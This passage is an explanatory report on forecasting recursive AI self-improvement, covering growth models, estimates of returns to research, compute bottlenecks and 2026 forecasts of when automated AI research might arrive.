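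A new paradigm might train systems by reinforcement from the start instead of on text, or use networks whose artificial neurons send brief pulses, as brain cells do, and run on chips designed for them. It might greatly reduce the data or energy a system needs. It might also remove a limit that more compute cannot. Every design builds in assumptions about the world, which help it learn quickly from limited data but can prevent it from learning things that do not fit those assumptions.

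Forecasters have very little evidence about when the next major change in AI methods will come. Someone might count three in the past fifteen years: AlexNet, which made deep neural networks the standard method in computer vision in 2012; the transformer in 2017; and reasoning models in 2024. If such changes arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 63%. Counting only the transformer lowers the estimate to 28%. Neither calculation measures how useful the next change would be or whether it would need a different kind of chip.

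A better method may also be hard to recognise. Laboratories have spent years adapting their chips and software to transformers, so a rival design may look worse until somebody pays to develop it at a similar scale. Companies have little reason to risk that money while existing methods keep improving, but they would have more reason if progress stopped. A slowdown in scaling could therefore lead to more research on alternatives, though that research might not find a better method.

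### How the routes combine

Progress on one route can multiply progress on another. If a new algorithm let each worker run on a quarter of the compute, the company with 62.5 million workers could run 250 million on the same chips. It could assign some of them to AI research, and if they found another improvement of this kind, recursive improvement would have begun.

The routes also compete for compute. Chips training a larger model cannot run AI workers at the same time, and workers doing research need chips for their experiments. A company would have to guess which use would bring the largest gain.

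Genewein and colleagues think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at the human level, because several obstacles would have to block all the routes at about that point. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. Their argument against a stop at the human level seems stronger than their expectation of a fairly smooth passage to weak ASI, because progress could easily continue past the typical person and still take a long time to reach the level of 30,000 experts.

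### Limits that would bind any superintelligence

Physics limits how fast and how energy-efficiently any machine can compute. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 GPU uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times as much. One operation can involve erasing a thousand bits or more, so the real room for improvement is smaller but still very large.

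The speed of light is a more immediate constraint on a system spread across the planet. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. In that time, a processor that takes one step every nanosecond takes 67 million steps. Very fast machines on different continents would therefore have to work largely independently rather than as a single mind.

Computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, also sets limits, but a recent result shows how little those limits can reveal about practical ability. The problem known as 3-SAT asks for yes-or-no values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially with *n*, and many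 other results about what computers cannot do quickly depended on it. Cook (2026) reports a disproof in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published its own the next day in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a proof that a Claude model discovered. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ particles in the observable universe. The refutation removed an apparent limit on all computers but did not help them solve any practical problem faster.

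Conversely, a limit can hold exactly and hardly matter. AI's proof that VP ≠ VNP rules out any short general formula for the exact permanent of a table of numbers. Yet in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient way to approximate the permanent as closely as desired when no number in the table is negative. Similarly, chess programs beat every person without searching every possible game.

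To show that an ASI could not do something useful, a theorist would have to prove that it could not even approximate it well. Such proofs exist for some problems, but Genewein and colleagues note that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it.

Incomplete information would also limit an ASI. For example, if small errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. Experiments also take time, however quickly an ASI analyses the results. If a study has to follow patients for five years, an ASI can't shorten it unless it finds an earlier sign that predicts the outcome.

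We can't tell from these limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or make fusion power cheap. People are subject to the same laws of physics and have often found ways around apparent obstacles, so the limits rule out an all-powerful machine but not one far more capable than people.

### One jump or a series of breakthroughs

Genewein and colleagues consider a series of separate transformations, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another, more likely than a single sudden change when a superintelligence is switched on. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such breakthroughs could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In the announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say they expect progress that fast once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without recursive improvement or further growth in compute.

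A huge number of artificial researchers would not produce a century of progress if most of them were waiting for experiments or repeating one another's mistakes. Some fields depend much less on experiments than others, which is a reason to expect breakthroughs at different times in different fields. Mathematics, for example, has already changed far more than robotics.

A single jump to superintelligence would require abilities in very different fields to improve at almost the same time. Recursive improvement could cause that if it quickly produced a much more general learner that needed little new data to master each field. Otherwise, governments and companies would have to respond to one upheaval while the next was beginning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the problems that could come in quick succession.

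In that case, the date of ASI would also be a poor guide to when its effects begin, because AI could outperform entire research communities in mathematics and software years before it did so in the slowest fields.

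## Modelling AI that improves AI

Economists and AI researchers have modelled mathematically whether recursive improvement would speed up with each round or fade. Their models show which measurements matter, but cannot be used to predict a date unless those measurements are good.

### What AI systems can improve

AI systems can improve their successors through better designs, better data or a better division of labour.

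Designs range from the structure of a network to the code that runs it. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as one example, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so faster multiplication makes the next model cheaper to train. The gains can be small. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

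According to Genewein and colleagues, AI is plausibly already improving AI through data too. When developers train a new model on an earlier model's checked solutions, the new model can learn to quickly solve problems that took the earlier one an hour. If the new model then spends an hour thinking, it may solve harder problems, and developers can train its successor on those solutions.

A better division of labour can speed up research without any change to the models. A laboratory might have one agent propose experiments, another write the code and a third look for mistakes, while people focus on the decisions that agents make badly. The extra research leads to better models, which can take over more of the roles.

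In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks using a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving itself. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. When a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, for example, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers sometimes get worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, still relies on human-designed benchmarks to tell which changes help.

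Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI must cross a threshold before it can keep improving itself. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that the equivalent threshold for AI is introspection, the ability to simulate its own workings and so predict what a change would do. Introspection may matter for a single program rewriting itself, but a laboratory can do without it. Human researchers improve networks they barely understand by training many variants and comparing the scores, and AI systems could do the same. Most growth models therefore describe a whole research organisation, with its people, chips and AI systems.

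### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is software quality, which could mean how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff makes progress half as fast once software is four times as good.

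While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Better software provides more researchers, but the remaining problems are harder. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady rate, and if λ is smaller, it slows down.

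Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.1 | 11.2 months | 84 months | 251 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and twenty make it about a million times better. An observer would struggle to tell the three cases apart early on, because after three doublings the fastest is only two and a half months ahead of the slowest. In the top row the growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 90 months.

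A slowing loop can still begin with very fast progress, because the supply of research labour could jump when AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so this would be enough for 20 million AI researchers. They think the true number could be ten times higher or lower, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models.

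If automation increased research labour a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would start about 32 times as fast, and the first doubling would take less than a week instead of six months. Even in the bottom row of the table, ten doublings would take under three months. This calculation assumes that research needs only labour, and nobody has tested the equation on such a large increase. But it shows that whether the loop sustains itself and whether progress would be fast are separate questions.

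### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the ratio is above 1, a fully automated loop would accelerate.

The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in 2025 that the ratio probably lay between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later made an estimate for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier made one for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for several fields. The table follows a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which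 added a new estimate.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

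Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calculated what such numbers would imply. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The same formula has progress becoming infinite less than two months later, so the model must stop being accurate soon after progress becomes this fast, if not before.

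The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although adding people to a field normally brings some duplication. One possible explanation is that researchers were also getting many more chips, and the estimate counts gains that the chips made possible as the effect of adding researchers. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make historical estimates too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

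Researchers also have trouble measuring both sides of the ratio. Most estimates measure software quality by the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, which may improve at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools, and including them might raise the ratio.

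Compute for experiments could change the answer. Ho and Whitfill found that counting it as a separate input cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. The conclusions of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) depend on how easily labour can replace compute. Ho and Whitfill propose settling these questions with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

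The estimates in the table also apply to research that AI has fully automated. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled partial automation, including hardware as well as software. In their model, according to Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation of both could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest.

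### Why cheaper AI researchers may not be enough

The growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that a large enough crowd of first-year students could outdo the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

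In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish the tasks it can do almost instantly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improved, AI could do more kinds of task, but the laboratory would have to spread the same chips across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, attributes 46% of their growth to software, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives a ratio of 3.45.

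Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. That figure depends on the model being right and on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations, which is a more useful result. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Laboratories could therefore remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how much compute each new model needs for the same work.

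The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it, but current agents fail at some short tasks that need judgement and succeed at much longer ones that a program can check. If the tasks AI still can't do are the ones that training on checkable tasks improves least, capability could be the limiting factor after all.

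### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar threshold for AI research, the recursive reproduction number:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a small improvement could raise later productivity by 6%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and research becomes 2% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 6/2, or 1.5, and improvements grow from one round to the next. If people could check so little of the AI's work that only a quarter of the gain reached the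 next system, *R* would be 0.75 and improvements would shrink each round.

In the standard model with full automation, where nothing is lost between one system and the next, *R* equals λ/β. Burtsev's version is more general because it also applies when people still do part of the research. A laboratory can cross the threshold without an AGI, and may stay below the threshold even with one if the AGI's work rarely passes review.

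*R* does not depend on how fast the laboratory is working. More chips or staff speed up progress without necessarily making it self-sustaining, so a steeper benchmark curve is only weak evidence that *R* has passed 1. If *R* is just above 1, progress looks ordinary at first. The length of each round also limits how fast gains can grow. If *R* is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system and make it a better researcher, an initial gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the laboratory runs.

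Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. The simulations place AGI halfway between present AI and the limit of current methods, and ASI four-fifths of the way. Burtsev set AGI to arrive in 2050 with no feedback, to match recent expert surveys.

| Recursive gain, *a* | Years until AGI | Years until ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
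| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Raising *a* from 3 to 6 makes AGI arrive four and a half years earlier and shortens the transition to ASI from about twelve years to less than three. Feedback changes the ASI date more because it has more time to accumulate before then. Two forecasters who nearly agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree widely on how long the transition to ASI would take. Even with *a* at 0.5, where *R* never reaches 1, ASI arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

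These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. The 72-year transition in the first row also depends heavily on the assumption that research productivity falls with the square of the remaining distance to the limit. If it fell in proportion to that distance and AGI still arrived in 2050, ASI would follow 32 years later. The general pattern would still hold, but the rows would differ less.

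In every simulation, *R* eventually falls below 1 as current methods approach their limit. A new kind of algorithm could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration, so progress might come in several bursts.

Laboratories can also form a self-amplifying loop together when none of them has one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an *R* of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, for a combined *R* of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that exchange ideas freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while those that mostly keep their work to themselves take 6.1, even though the open ones put in less effort. Secrecy might therefore slow the whole field even if it helps the leading company stay ahead.

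### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project models this kind of loop to forecast dates. Its AI Futures Model first simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally the progress automated researchers would make.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. METR had put the increase in the pace of progress at a doubling and attributed 80% of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

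They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
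| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that a software explosion occurs | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of the dates than it seems. Several use Anthropic's own figures or METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a mistake in either would move several dates in the same direction.

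Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A straight-line extrapolation reaches 100% in about November 2027. But that date depends heavily on the last part of the curve, and the remaining work is probably harder than the work AI took over first. Even at 100%, a laboratory that still needs people for high-level supervision does not yet have an SAR.

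The February 2027 date is the least convincing. In the median simulation behind it, AI's research taste matched by September 2026 that of a median human researcher, which is hard to reconcile with agents' failures on open-ended research. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations.

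### Why their own model gave this speed under 4%

A simpler model that Lifland and colleagues published in August helps explain why an acceleration of 1.7 by November looked so unlikely even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive one. The simpler model assumes that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, grows exponentially in the part above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could fully automate coding. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

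By November, these assumptions give a coding uplift of only 2.5. Even if AI sped up all research as much as coding, the square-root calculation used earlier would turn that into an overall acceleration of less than 1.3. An acceleration of 1.7 needs an uplift of about 6.5. If the uplift was already that high in November and the doubling time remained five months, the date for automated coding would move from May 2028 to about August 2027. Most of the surprise could have come from underestimating how useful AI already was, rather than how quickly its usefulness was growing.

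Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. The model's earlier dates had also depended on judgement. In the spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That helped move the median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

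A measurement that contradicts a model may itself be partly wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall ratio as low as 1.3, and it could not publish most of the evidence behind the 80%. Someone who had trusted the model in August should therefore have settled on a figure somewhat below 1.7. Only someone who now thinks the model was badly wrong should use 1.7 itself, and they should also put less trust in the model's simulations of what happens next.

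Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, the group's overall forecast is that SAR will probably arrive during 2027 and that the broader TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts imply a very fast transition. For example, if SAR had a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance, TED-AI would also arrive before 2028 in two-thirds of the cases where SAR did. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

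### Cotra's extrapolation and Thorstad's objection

Cotra drew a similar conclusion without a detailed simulation. Anthropic had written in its filing for the sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. If AI now lets researchers do in about a month what used to take a year, and better AI keeps shortening that time, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

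Acceleration could compound that quickly if it followed the pattern Solomonoff described. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles again each time AI gains what used to be a year's worth of progress. The first year's worth then takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on, all within the next twelve months.

METR's published data do not yet show this compounding. Its estimate of 1.9 comes from fitting two straight lines, so it describes progress that sped up once, in October 2025, and then stayed at the higher speed for a year. AI's contribution may still have grown during that year, since METR thinks other causes mattered more at the beginning. But the measured speed did not keep rising, so the case for compounding rests on METR's judgement about causes, which is largely redacted.

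Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that accelerating growth eventually reaches physical limits. He concludes that predicting an intelligence explosion requires unusually strong evidence, which he thinks its advocates have not provided.

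The history of computer chips supports part of this objection. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so ideas had clearly become harder to find. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over that period. The returns to research were therefore around 5, far above the threshold of 1. Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. Even so, harder ideas rule out acceleration only if they get harder fast enough.

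Thorstad's objection is stronger against the assumption that growth would stay hyperbolic for long. The models usually keep λ and β constant while software improves hundreds or thousands of times, and no historical data can show that they would stay constant on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues agree that the returns must eventually fall below 1.

Even a temporary acceleration could have enormous effects, however. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast after nine doublings of software efficiency, which is a gain of about 500 times. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year, and at that rate the field would need less than six years to make a gain that large. It has therefore probably made such gains before, but while its supply of chips was also growing rapidly.

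## When ideas and experiments become the limit

Suppose AI speeds up four-fifths of the work in a research project tenfold but doesn't speed up the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 for the faster part and 20 for the rest, so it finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI made the faster part instant, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could finish at most 5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with AI's speed in place of the number of workers. Economists who doubt that recursive improvement will be fast often start from this calculation, then add that experiments need chips and that good ideas run out.

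### The slowest step

Ordinary software development already shows this kind of gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding was only about 36% of the work behind a release. The true share is probably higher, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have had little use. An AI laboratory may also lose less of the gain than a software company, since it can adopt a better training method without finding customers for it.

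Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its parts in fixed proportions, but researchers can often change the mix. When coding is cheap, for example, a team can try ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to try. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed and Amdahl's law holds exactly. In the model by Tadepalli, if people must still do a share *h* of the tasks, unlimited AI labour on the others can speed up research by a factor of at most

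*h*^(−1/(1−σ))

With *h* at 20%, the limit is 5 when σ is 0, but about 62 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. At that value, a tenfold speed-up of the other tasks would make research 5.2 times as fast, compared with 3.6 times when σ is 0. Models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which gives limits from 25 to about 130. These values draw on studies of how businesses replace workers with machinery, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. The fivefold limit depends on the extreme assumption that σ is 0, but some limit exists whenever σ is below 1, unless AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

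The bottleneck can also be in the technology that researchers are trying to improve. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some processes also have a ceiling. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, whereas other methods have improved by factors of hundreds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore think AI progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", which end when the part that AI does not improve accounts for most of the cost. They suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a model run faster, and less with choosing a new network design.

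### Whether researchers can replace computing power

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train models to find out whether it works. Extra AI researchers produce more ideas but no more chips to test them on. Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using a standard formula called a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

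*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ). Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, which matches this case with γ = 1/2.

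The table shows what happens to research effort if a laboratory adds labour but no compute, again with γ at one half.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0× | 1,000× | 250,000× |

At σ = 0.5, having a million times as many researchers achieves hardly more than having ten times as many, because they all wait for the same chips. At σ = 2, the researchers keep making progress, for instance by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

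This difference carries over to the growth equation, in which λ measures how strongly research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, fully automated research on fixed hardware accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ(1−γ) must exceed β, which is harder. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find. But then a fixed group of human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

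One paper estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can substitute for labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than the relative price had changed. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

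Their second version counts experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

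Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. The second has a more basic problem, because it relies on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. That report put research at a third of the amount spent on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to every company in every year. This assumption held constant the number of large experiments a company could run, so the data could hardly show companies substituting people for experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

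No better estimate has replaced these two. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive and did not offer a new value of σ.

Laboratories could get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. People already rely on such predictions, so a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. Those conditions would change if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests. But some methods help only at large scale, so tests on small models would not reveal them.

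OpenAI's use of its compute suggests that more research labour is still useful. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Its managers apparently valued this AI labour more than the experiments the same chips could have run. That could change as the share grows. OpenAI did not publish the starting share, which may have been tiny.

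### Good ideas run out

Each idea can be found only once, and AI researchers have already used some of the easiest. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the best-known example from another field, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the steady improvement of computer chips took an 18-fold rise in research effort.

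The usual reply is that AI workers can multiply far faster than human ones. The chip industry's research workforce grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to run a fixed AI workload to a third each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI workers on the same chips after about 32 months.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because ideas may be getting harder to find much faster in AI than they did in chip-making. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. On that assumption, each doubling of research effort produces about one doubling of efficiency, compared with roughly five doublings of transistors in the chip industry. An 18-fold increase in effort, which produced twenty doublings for chips, would therefore produce only about four for AI.

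That comparison may underestimate the returns to AI research. It is exact only if progress has fully adjusted to the growth in research effort, but laboratories have hired so quickly that much of the benefit may still be to come. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the source of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

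The wider economy is a less useful guide. Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that American productivity growth is lower than it was in the 1950s and 1960s, even though research has expanded. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, but the White House's science office appears to blame institutional problems at universities and federal funding agencies. If the White House is right, the slowdown may be weak evidence about AI companies, which do not depend on those institutions for most of their work.

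### A break-even point for the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a test using Epoch AI's capability index. By their estimate, raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. With returns of 1, finding the next 15% at the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, AI supplies the extra effort and progress can sustain its own acceleration. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company also adds people or chips.

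Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point on the index has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore has about 60% of the required strength, though they think the gain per point has been rising. METR's survey of technical workers suggests a weaker loop. Respondents thought AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, while the index rose about 14 points. That is a gain of only about 3% per point, although most of those workers may use AI less intensively than staff at a leading laboratory do.

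The break-even point is as uncertain as the gain. The table still assumes that research effort triples each year and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
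| 3× | Pretraining (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
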